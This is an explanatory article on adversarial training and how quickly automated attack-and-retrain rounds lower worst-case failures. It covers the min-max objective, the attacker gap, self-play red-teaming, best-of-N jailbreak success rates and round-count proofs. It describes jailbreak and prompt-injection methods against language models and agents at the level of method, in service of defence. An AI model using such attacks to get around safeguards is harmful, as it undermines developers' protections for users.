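# How quickly automated attack rounds reduce worst-case failures in adversarial training

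## The attack-and-retrain loop and what it tries to minimise

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. The attacker, normally another program, searches for an input that the current model gets wrong. The training code then adjusts the model to get that input right, and the search begins again on the adjusted model. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. Developers of language models now use it to stop a model from helping with harmful requests or obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email. One attack step followed by one model update is called a round. Rounds often take a lot of computation, so it matters how many are needed before even the worst possible input does little damage, and whether any number is enough.

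The standard form of the method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's networks reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. After ordinary training, it read 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% once a simple one-step attack had altered the pixels. In each round of adversarial training, an attack program first alters a training picture, such as a seven. It changes the brightness of the pixels in 40 small steps, each in a direction that raises the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. No pixel may end up more than 0.3 from its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The training code then adjusts the network's weights slightly to move its answer to the altered picture towards "seven". After many such rounds,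 the network read 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% of digits under the strongest attack the team tried.

### The min-max problem

The quantity that these rounds are meant to lower has a compact definition:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \ell(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written θ. The pair (x, y) is an example with its right answer, such as a picture and the label "seven", and 𝔼 means an average over all the examples the model might meet. In practice the average is over a finite training set, as in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019). The allowed set S(x) contains every input the attacker may substitute for x, and x′ is the substitute it picks. The loss ℓ(θ, x′, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on x′ when the right answer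 is y.

In the formula, the attacker first finds the allowed input with the highest loss for each example. Training then adjusts θ to minimise the average of these highest losses, which is the worst-case loss. Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, and Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The worst-case loss is an appealing objective because a value close to zero would mean that hardly any example has an allowed attack that works, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This applies only to inputs within S(x). The objective takes each example's maximum loss over S(x) and then averages the results, so a rare example on which the model always fails adds very little to the total.

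Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives a reason to expect training on attacked inputs to lower the worst-case loss. If the attacker has found the true maximum and the loss varies smoothly, the gradient of the loss at that input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition strictly holds for their networks, because the loss has kinks and the attacker finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily during training.

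### What the attacker may change

For images, the allowed set S(x) is usually a small box around the original picture. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, aiming for S(x) to contain only pictures that look alike to a person. If the box is too large, no amount of training can bring the worst-case loss near zero. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can classify well.

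Language has no such box, so *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) takes x to be a harmful request and defines the allowed set as every prompt an adversary can build from it while keeping its harmful intent, for example by rephrasing it or adding text at the end. Because a language model samples its answers at random, the loss becomes the probability that the answer to the altered prompt gives real help with the original request. For a model that reads files and browses the web, the allowed set is any text an outsider can place in what it reads. In the environments that OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes, the attacker might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. A written threat model for each environment specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a success.

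Trying every member of the set is infeasible in either case. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8 in either direction leaves up to 17 whole-number choices for each, so there can be about 10^3780 pictures. Llama 3, an open language model, has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), so adding 20 freely chosen tokens to the end of a request gives about 10^102 possible prompts, even if the request itself is unchanged. Each prompt also needs several sampled answers to estimate how often it works.

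Instead of searching over text, some researchers attack the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, where gradients can guide the search as they do with pixels. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, called latent adversarial training. It makes the inner search much easier, but the search now covers a set of allowed activations rather than a set of allowed prompts. A small box of activations contains points that no text produces, and some dangerous texts may lie outside it, so a low worst-case loss over the box does not guarantee a low worst-case loss over prompts.

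### The attacker gap

Since nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, real training replaces it with whatever the attacker finds. Write A(θ, x, y) for the input that a particular attacker returns when it faces the model θ and the example (x, y). The loss on those inputs is the attacked loss, and the shortfall is the attacker gap:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(\theta,x',y)\Big]}_{\text{worst-case loss}}\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\big]}_{\text{attacked loss}}\;+\;\text{attacker gap}$$

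The gap between the worst-case loss and the attacked loss is never negative, because the worst-case loss is the maximum over a set of inputs that includes the attacker's choice. Training minimises only the attacked loss. An update can therefore lower the attacked loss and widen the gap by the same amount, which leaves the worst-case loss unchanged even though the training curve, which tracks only the attacked loss, falls.

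Mądry and colleagues report that their adversarially trained CIFAR10 network classified 50.0% of test pictures correctly under a 7-step attack, the same kind used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same pixel limit. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.500 under the 7-step attack and 0.542 under the 20-step attack, so the gap between the 7-step attack and the worst case is at least 0.042 on this network. The gap may be much larger, because running attacks gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and an upper limit requires a proof.

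A perfect attacker has zero gap on every model. Such attackers exist for simple models. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) points out that the best attack on a linear classifier has a closed formula, so no search is necessary. On anything larger, the attacker falls short, and it can do so in different ways.

The attack program may stop at an input that is bad for the model when a worse one of the same sort is within reach. For images, Wang and colleagues check for this by using the gradient at the current point to estimate how much further the loss could rise anywhere in the box. When the estimate is zero, the search has converged, though perhaps on a local maximum well below the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found local maxima with nearly equal loss.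 This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. Results for text attacks seem less consistent. Hu and colleagues released an adversarially trained version of the language model Qwen2.5-14B and reported that an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 0% of 100 test requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues re-tested the model with an attack of the same name and found a 35% success rate, but they caution that comparisons on this attack depend on its implementation and budget.

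An attacker may also miss whole kinds of failure. More effort of the same sort does not find them, so the update does not correct them. In the same re-test, an attack that tried up to 1,000 random variations of each request succeeded on 1% of requests. A developer with only that attack would have thought the model nearly safe.

The attacker may also be maximising the wrong objective. Attacks on image classifiers usually maximise a smooth substitute for the error, such as cross-entropy, because the number of mistakes has no useful gradient. Mianjy and Arora object that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so raising it doesn't guarantee a mistake. They have the attacker maximise a mirrored version of the loss that bounds the error from below. In their two-class setting, both losses peak at the same input, so the choice matters only when the search stops before reaching that peak,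 as nearly all searches do.

With language models, the judge is generally another model, and it both misses harmful answers and flags harmless ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues counted an answer as harmful when an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5. In one test, models had to continue a blog post recommending payday loans to gambling addicts. One model wrote that gambling addicts should never take these loans, and it failed with a score of 0.56. Another began the post as instructed, with a title about how payday loans can help, and passed with 0.43. The measured loss leaves out harms that the judge misses, while false alarms can push it above the true worst case.

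### Three loops, and what a round costs in each

Papers use the term "adversarial training" for three procedures whose rounds differ in size by orders of magnitude. Five rounds of one may take more computation than thousands of rounds of another.

In the digit example, the program attacks each batch of pictures afresh, takes a single gradient step on the model, and discards the attacked pictures. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues has the same structure. Each round is tiny, and a training run contains thousands. The attack takes most of the computation. With 7 attack steps, a round needs eight forward-and-backward passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one. He and colleagues estimate that an 8-step attack on activations takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, where each update also trains on unattacked text. Theorems about this loop are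 often stated only in terms of the number of updates, but Mianjy and Arora separately bound the number of training steps and the number of attack steps per training step. The total computation is the product of the two.

In the second procedure, the attacker works on a frozen model until it has collected a large number of successful attacks. The developers add these to a store, and the model trains on the store before the attacker returns. There are few rounds, perhaps five or ten, and each is long. Akhondzadeh and colleagues run a variant that rebuilds the store each round instead of adding to it. Each of their rounds makes about 228,000 attack attempts. The training that follows is small by comparison. Across their runs, they planned between 8 and 104 updates per round, with fewer as successful attacks became rarer. In the first round on Qwen2.5-14B, training stopped after 13 updates because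 five in a row had produced no harmful answer to learn from. By then the model had produced roughly 400 answers to attacked prompts, compared with the 228,000 attempts made to find those prompts. They state that an iteration is "not a fixed amount of optimization or compute".

Even the number of attempts is a poor measure for comparing attacks, because attempts differ in how much computation they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures that computation for three common types of attack. One puts the request into a ready-made template, which takes almost no computation beyond the target model's own answer. Another adds a pass through an attacking language model, and a third, guided by gradients, scores 128 candidate strings at every step.

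In self-play, an attacker model and a defender model train at the same time, which removes the pause between attack and repair. Both train by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single language model plays both parts. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request. As defender, it answers the rewritten request, and a judge model labels the exchange. The outcome of the game is zero-sum. The harmless seeds prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the two sides together with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that earlier teams had reported to be unstable for this purpose. OpenAI trained its attacker GPT‑Red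 through self-play against a collection of defenders.

A round of self-play is one batch of such games followed by one update. Rounds are quick because the attacker writes each prompt in one go, using what it has already learned about attacking, instead of searching at length for each input. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44 to 48% more time than training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. A complete run on a model with 8 billion parameters, with some ordinary supervised training mixed in, took three hours and 32 minutes. Relying on a learned attacker also affects the gap, because the attacker that sets the attacked loss is only half-trained for much of the run. A fall in attack success can therefore mean that the defender has improved or just that the attacker is weak.

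## What it means for the loop to have converged

"Converged" can refer to at least four different conditions in adversarial training, though people naturally use it when the attacked loss stops falling from one round to the next. A model can meet one condition while failing another badly, and none of them guarantees a low worst-case loss. In the table, φ(θ) is the worst-case loss of the model with parameters θ, and ε and δ are small tolerances chosen in advance.

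| Condition | Exact requirement |
|---|---|
| Near-optimality | φ(θ) is at most ε above the lowest value that φ takes for any parameters |
| Near-stationarity | The slope of φ at θ, or of a smoothed version of φ, is at most ε in size |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium | Neither the attacker nor the model can improve its own result by more than ε by changing alone |
| Resistance to a given attacker | A particular attacker with k attempts per request succeeds on at most a share δ of the requests |

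### Near the lowest achievable loss

Near-optimality means that no other setting of the parameters would do much better against a perfect attacker, but the best setting may still do badly. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that this can happen with linear classifiers, which score each label by a weighted sum of the pixels. Once the attacker may change the pixels by more than a certain amount, no linear classifier has a lower worst-case loss than the one whose weights are all zero. That classifier gives every label the same probability, whatever the picture. With ten labels, its cross-entropy loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, and further training cannot lower the worst-case loss below that.

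They also sketch a model with a single parameter θ and a single input, x = 1, on which the loss is ln(1 + e^(θx)). Without an attacker, training pushes θ towards large negative values, where the loss approaches zero. This still happens if an attacker can shift x by up to 0.6, because the input stays positive. But an attacker who can shift x by 1.2 can make it −0.2, where a large negative θ produces a large loss. The best choice is then θ = 0, which has a worst-case loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as answering every yes-or-no question with "50%".

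Nobody can directly check whether a large neural network is near-optimal, because that requires knowing both the model's own worst-case loss, which only a perfect attacker could find, and the lowest worst-case loss of any parameter setting. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) notes that finding the best setting is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every problem of this kind. Theorems that cover neural networks therefore usually guarantee something weaker.

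### Near a stationary point

Gradient methods stop where the slope is zero, so the usual weaker goal is a setting of θ where the worst-case loss is nearly flat. This goal is complicated because the worst-case loss is a maximum over inputs. As θ changes, the worst input can jump, and the worst-case loss has a kink where it does. In the one-parameter model with shifts of up to 1.2, the worst input is −0.2 when θ is negative and 2.2 when θ is positive, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from −0.1 to 1.1 at θ = 0.

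On either side of zero, the slope in this example is always at least 0.1 in size, however close θ comes to the optimum. A test that asked for a slope below 0.05 would reject θ = 0.000001, which is as good as optimal for any practical purpose. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, point out this problem and measure the slope of a smoothed function instead, the Moreau envelope:

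$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\Big[\varphi(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2\Big]$$

The envelope's value at θ is the lowest total, over all settings θ′, of the worst-case loss at θ′ and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from θ to θ′. A larger constant λ makes the penalty smaller. The envelope's slope at θ is the distance to the θ′ that gives the lowest total, divided by λ. The slope is large when moving some distance from θ lowers the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty, and close to zero when the best θ′ is almost at θ.

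In the one-parameter model with θ = 0.01 and λ = 1, the best destination is θ′ = 0, so the envelope has a slope of 0.01, while the worst-case loss has a slope of about 1.1. Jin and colleagues give a general guarantee for when the loss varies smoothly and λ is small enough. If the envelope's slope at θ is at most ε, some setting within λε of θ is stationary up to ε. At a kink, being stationary up to ε means that the range between the slopes on the two sides includes a value of magnitude at most ε.

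A stationary point can be a very bad model. Suppose that half the examples are at x = 0.1, where the right answer is "no", and half are at x = 0.9, where it is "yes". The attacker can shift x by up to 0.1. The model's score for "yes" is a·max(0, x − b) + c, and training uses the usual logistic loss. If b = 3 and c = 0, no allowed input reaches b, so the first term of the score is always zero. Small changes to a or b then have no effect, and any change to c raises the loss on one label more than it lowers it on the other. The worst-case loss is 0.69, the same as always answering "50%". Its slope is zero at this point, and so is the slope of its Moreau envelope with λ = 1. But with a = 40, b = 0.5 and c = −6, the same model has a worst-case loss of about 0.0025.

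Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found something similar in deep networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10. A larger pixel limit made it harder for training to leave the high-loss region around the initial weights, and some runs ended with a classifier that gives every picture the same answer. Such a classifier is the best possible in the linear case with a large limit, but they describe the region where the deep networks get stuck as suboptimal.

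### At an equilibrium

An equilibrium concerns the attacker and the model together. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines it first for players who do not randomise, which game theorists call a pure Nash equilibrium. No attack would fool the current classifier better than the current attack, and no classifier would do better against that attack. Such a pair may not exist, as a game with two models and two attacks shows. The numbers are the model's loss:

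| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |

Both models have a worst-case loss of 1, so each is optimal among fixed models, but neither is part of a pure equilibrium. If the developer deploys Model A, the attacker uses Attack 1. Model B is better against Attack 1, so the developer switches to it. The attacker then switches to Attack 2, and the developer returns to Model A. Each update fixes the failure the attacker just found, but the worst-case loss never drops below 1.

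The developer can do better by choosing a model at random for each query. If Model A answers with probability q, Attack 1 succeeds with probability q and Attack 2 with probability 1 − q. The larger of these probabilities is smallest at q = 1/2, where both are 0.5. An attacker who picks each attack with probability 1/2 causes an average loss of 0.5 whichever model answers. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so these two 50/50 strategies form a Nash equilibrium with a worst-case loss of 0.5.

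This improvement depends on hiding from the attacker which model will answer. An attacker who could find out would succeed every time, and one who could repeat the same attack ten times, with the model redrawn each time, would succeed at least once in 99.9% of cases.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the game between an attacker and a classifier always has approximate Nash equilibria if both sides can randomise. It also gives algorithms that learn a suitable mixture of classifiers. Finding such mixtures is harder than proving they exist. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes the general methods for finding mixed equilibria in continuous games as impractical or infeasible for this game, and notes that some of them do not apply to an attacker confined to a bounded set. An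 ordinary training run also produces a single set of weights rather than a mixture.

At an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than ε by changing alone. If the attacker may use any allowed attack, the developer's worst-case loss is then within 2ε of the lowest that any mixture can reach. This is because the best attack on the developer's mixture raises the loss by at most ε above its current value. Any other mixture would lose at least the current value minus ε to the current attacker, and at least as much to the best attack against it. In the game above, the lowest worst-case loss is 0.5, so even an exact equilibrium leaves the model failing half the time. Safety proofs for self-play therefore need a further assumption about what the defender can achieve.

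### Who moves first

Jin and colleagues object to using equilibria as the standard for training a single model, because the definition assumes that the two players move at the same time. In adversarial training, the developer picks a model first, and the attacker picks an attack after seeing it. In their example, the loss is sin(x + y), where the developer chooses x and the attacker chooses y. An attacker who moves second can raise the loss to 1 whatever x is. If the attacker had to move first, the developer could lower the loss to −1, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. But a developer who moves first always has a best choice if the loss is continuous and each player's choices form a closed and bounded set.

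The order of play also changes which small adjustments to a model are improvements. In another example from Jin and colleagues, the loss is −x² + 5xy − y², with the model's x and the attacker's y both at zero. If the attack stays at y = 0, the loss is −x², which the model can lower by moving x in either direction, so the pair is not an equilibrium. But an attacker who sees the new x can respond with y = 2.5x, which raises the loss to 5.25x², so the model does better to stay at x = 0. They call such a pair a local minimax point.

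A result on gradient training bears on how to divide effort between attack and repair. If both players move in small steps and the attacker's steps grow ever larger relative to the model's, the stable resting points are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. With a fixed ratio between the steps, training can settle at points that are not optimal in this sense for either order of play, or cycle without settling. The result supports searching thoroughly for attacks before each model update, but it covers only behavior near a resting point and does not bound the number of rounds.

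### Against an attacker with a fixed budget

Developers mostly report the last condition in the table, because they can measure it. They choose an attacker, a number of attempts per request and a judge, and count the requests on which the model fails. Fiez and colleagues make a version of this the training goal. Their method minimises the highest loss achieved by any attack algorithm on a given list, so its guarantee does not require a perfect attacker, but it does require the algorithms to respond smoothly to changes in the model. The attacked loss for that list then converges, but the attacker gap can be any size.

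The result also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A test that tries each of a few hundred requests once would probably miss a success rate of 0.05% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 10,000.

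An attack can be counted as successful on a request if any of k attempts succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If each attempt has a p = 90% chance of success and k = 10, the first rule gives a success rate of almost 100% and the stricter rule gives 35%. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the first rule is the relevant one for a harm that needs to happen only once.

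Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repetition without any attack at all. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five language models. First they took one answer per request, built from the most likely token at each step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to the same request, with the usual randomness. The figures are the shares of requests that produced at least one answer the judge called harmful:

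| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise may come from false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. Even so, testing only one answer per request misses behaviour that many users would eventually encounter.

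Real attempts are not independent and do not all have the same success rate, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Requests differ in how hard they are to break. An average rate of 0.05% could mean that every request has that rate, or that one request in a thousand has a rate of 50% and the rest are unbreakable. After 1,000 attempts on each request, the attacker would have broken about 39% of the requests in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Repeating a prompt adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer to it. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. The formula still gives an upper limit for such an attacker if p is the success rate of the best possible prompt for the request and each attempt starts a fresh conversation, because learning cannot raise an attempt's chance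 of success above p.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences between requests by assuming that their per-attempt success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on how many requests have rates close to zero. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of only about 2.5. If all requests had the same rate, the unbroken share would shrink exponentially.

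The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of attempts allowed. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to letters and capitalization with attacks written by a language model trained for the task. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker succeeded on more of the 159 test requests in a single attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker.

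Small tests also tend to give optimistic forecasts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. When they put each request's observed rate into the simple formula, the forecast was 12 percentage points too low on average and never too high. The formula gave no chance of success to a request that had failed all 100 times. Fitting the beta distribution cut the average error to 1.7 points. They caution that the fitted values hold only for the combination of requests, attacker, model and judge that produced them.

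### What a test without failures establishes

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how much a developer can conclude from finding no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

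After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the model failed at that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 tests with no failures.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn at random in the same way as the test inputs, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. Even though the rewording wasn't meant to trick the target, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B.

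The smallest of these estimates are hard to confirm. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They checked the method against 10,000 direct samples per request, far too few to detect a rate of 1 in 8 million. The high rates are easier to check, and direct sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner.

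In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether it did. They then take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each p to −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest value on this scale should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger deployment.

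The forecasts use p, the probability that one answer to a given query is a failure. They cover three quantities: the highest p among all n queries, the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each query receives one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This last chance can be high even if no single query has a high p.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and extrapolated from small samples of them. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. About a third of their forecasts of the highest p were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because this takes little computation, but a smaller experiment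 that counted any answer with a key term also gave accurate forecasts. The deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and both drew on the same source of queries. The researchers did not study attackers who adapt to the model, so the forecasts address the scale of deployment but not the attacker gap.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

For each model and attack, *Risk Under Pressure* plots the share of requests broken against the average computation per request and notes where the share reaches 50%. Two models with similar success rates can require very different amounts of computation to break. Within ten attempts, the template attack broke 99% of 200 requests on the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested (0.5 billion parameters) and 94% on the largest (7 billion). The computation needed to reach 50% was 2.8 times higher on the larger model for this attack and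 20 times higher for the gradient-guided attack, though much of the second increase comes from running a model about 15 times the size.

The choice of attack can even reverse which model appears more robust. The paper tests Qwen3-4B and a version given additional safety training by reinforcement learning. An attacker model that rewrites its prompts broke 98% of requests on the original and 75% on the safety-trained version. The gradient-guided attack broke 36% on the original and 67% on the safety-trained version. The paper's explanation is that the safety training used attacks in natural language, while the gradient-guided attack finds strings unlike anything in that training.

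Attack success can also level off while the model remains vulnerable. When attack strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model were used on Qwen3-8B, success rose quickly and then stayed near 15%. The paper attributes this ceiling to the quality of the strings and the robustness of the target, so more computation of the same kind would not have helped. All of its curves stop at ten attempts per request, and none of its attacks adapts to a particular defence. Attacks that never reach 50% success against a model in these tests could still do so if the attacker made more attempts or adapted to the model's defences.

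## Round counts when there are finitely many candidate models

When a developer chooses from a finite list of models, rather than training a large network, it can be proved that the result is near-optimal after an explicit number of rounds. Suppose the list has N = 1,024 fixed candidates, and training changes only the probability of using each one. An attack is a rule that replaces every example with an allowed input, and M(i, a) is the average loss of candidate i under attack a, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mixture p uses candidate i with probability p(i). Its loss under attack a, M(p, a), is the average of the candidates' losses weighted by these probabilities. The value of the game, v, is the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture can reach.

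### Reweighting the candidates

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) analyses a rule for adjusting the mixture, now called multiplicative weights. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and its probability in the mixture is its share of the total weight. In round t, the attacker responds to the current mixture p_t with an attack a_t. The developer tests all 1,024 candidates against a_t and multiplies the weight of each by e^(−ηM(i, a_t)), where η is a small positive step size. With η = 0.2, a candidate that fails on every example loses 18% of its weight, and one that never fails keeps all of it.

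The proof follows the total weight W_t, which shrinks quickly whenever the mixture does badly:

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta M(i,a_t)}\ \le\ e^{-\eta M(p_t,a_t)+\eta^2/8}$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound that applies because every loss lies between 0 and 1. The total starts at N, so multiplying the inequalities for all T rounds gives an upper limit on the final total. There is also a lower limit, because the total is at least the weight of any single candidate, which is e raised to −η times that candidate's summed loss. Combining the two limits, taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

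$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p_t,a_t)\ \le\ \min_i\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} M(i,a_t)\;+\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}$$

The last two terms are smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where they add up to √(ln N / (2T)). This sum bounds the average regret, which is the extra loss per round compared with the best single candidate in hindsight. So far the proof holds for any attacker, even one that picks attacks at random.

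Two more steps lead to the worst-case loss. The best possible mixture loses at most v to every attack, so it loses at most v on average over the T attacks, and at least one candidate does no worse than that. The first term on the right is therefore at most v. Now let g_t be the attacker gap in round t, and let p̄ be the average of the T mixtures. No attack can cost p̄ more than the average of the worst-case losses of p₁ to p_T, so

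$$\max_a M(\bar p,a)\ \le\ v+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

With 1,024 candidates and a perfect attacker, the averaged mixture is within 0.05 of v after 1,387 rounds. Getting within 0.01 takes about 34,657 rounds, because reducing the excess by a factor of five takes 25 times as many rounds. The original bound from Freund and Schapire, √(2 ln N / T) + ln N / T, is looser and would require about 5,800 rounds for 0.05. These figures cover the hardest possible game, so an actual run may need fewer rounds.

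The attacker's average gap adds directly to the bound. If the attacks fall short of the worst case by 0.1 on average, the guarantee stays above v + 0.1 however long training lasts. Even with a weak attacker, the best candidate's average loss on the attacks found is a valid lower limit on v, because every one of those attacks is real. If that average is 0.3, no mixture of these candidates has a worst-case loss below 0.3, so the developer needs better candidates to get below it, and more rounds won't help.

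The bound covers the averaged mixture because the proof bounds only averages over rounds. The last mixture may be worse than the bound. In the game with two models and two attacks, for example, each attack can tip the weights past the optimal even split. At least one of the T mixtures must be as good as the bound, since they cannot all be worse than their average. If the attacker is perfect, the developer can find that mixture by looking for the round with the lowest attacked loss. Otherwise, that round may be the one in which the attacker did worst.

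The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, so doubling the list of candidates adds about 139 rounds at an excess of 0.05. But the developer must test every candidate in every round, which already means 1.4 million tests over 1,387 rounds. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same bound gives about 2.2 trillion rounds if every possible setting counts as a candidate. The developer would also have to keep a separate weight for each of the 2^(16 billion) settings, which is impossible.

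### When one candidate never fails

The counts drop sharply if one of the 1,024 candidates is right on every allowed input, even if the developer doesn't know which. When every question has a yes-or-no answer, the developer can use a procedure called halving, which deploys a majority vote of all candidates that have not yet made a mistake. An attack on the vote succeeds only if at least half of these candidates get the input wrong, and the developer then removes the ones that did. At most 512 candidates remain after one successful attack, 256 after two, and one after ten. That last candidate never fails, so no attacker can succeed more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 times. The vote is a single fixed model, and this limit holds even if the attacker knows exactly how it will answer. However, each query may require running hundreds of candidates.

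Ordinary retraining can take far longer. Suppose 1,023 of the 1,024 candidates each fail on a different input, and the developer deploys any candidate that handles all the stored attacks. Each attack then rules out only one candidate, so a developer who picks unluckily needs 1,023 rounds to reach the one that never fails. A majority vote would have withstood all these attacks from the start, since 1,023 of the candidates get each of these inputs right.

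*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) extends the argument to infinite families of models. The developer has no description of the allowed inputs, only a perfect attack oracle. Given a model and an example, the oracle either returns an allowed input that the model gets wrong or confirms that none exists. The paper's algorithm, CycleRobust, checks the training examples in turn. Whenever the oracle finds an attack, the algorithm stores it and updates the model. It stops after a complete pass without a successful attack.

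The limit on successful attacks is the family's Littlestone dimension, which is the depth d of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every sequence of yes-or-no answers, from the root to a leaf, matches some model in the family. An opponent who walks down the tree and always declares the model's answer wrong can force d mistakes, and the best update rule never makes more. A tree of depth d needs 2^d different models, so a list of 1,024 has a dimension of at most 10. With m training examples, CycleRobust needs at most 11 passes, or 11m queries to the oracle. The final model has no failures on the training examples. Montasser and colleagues also prove that, if m is large enough, it fails on at most a share ε of new examples with probability 1 − δ. The required m is proportional to (10 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

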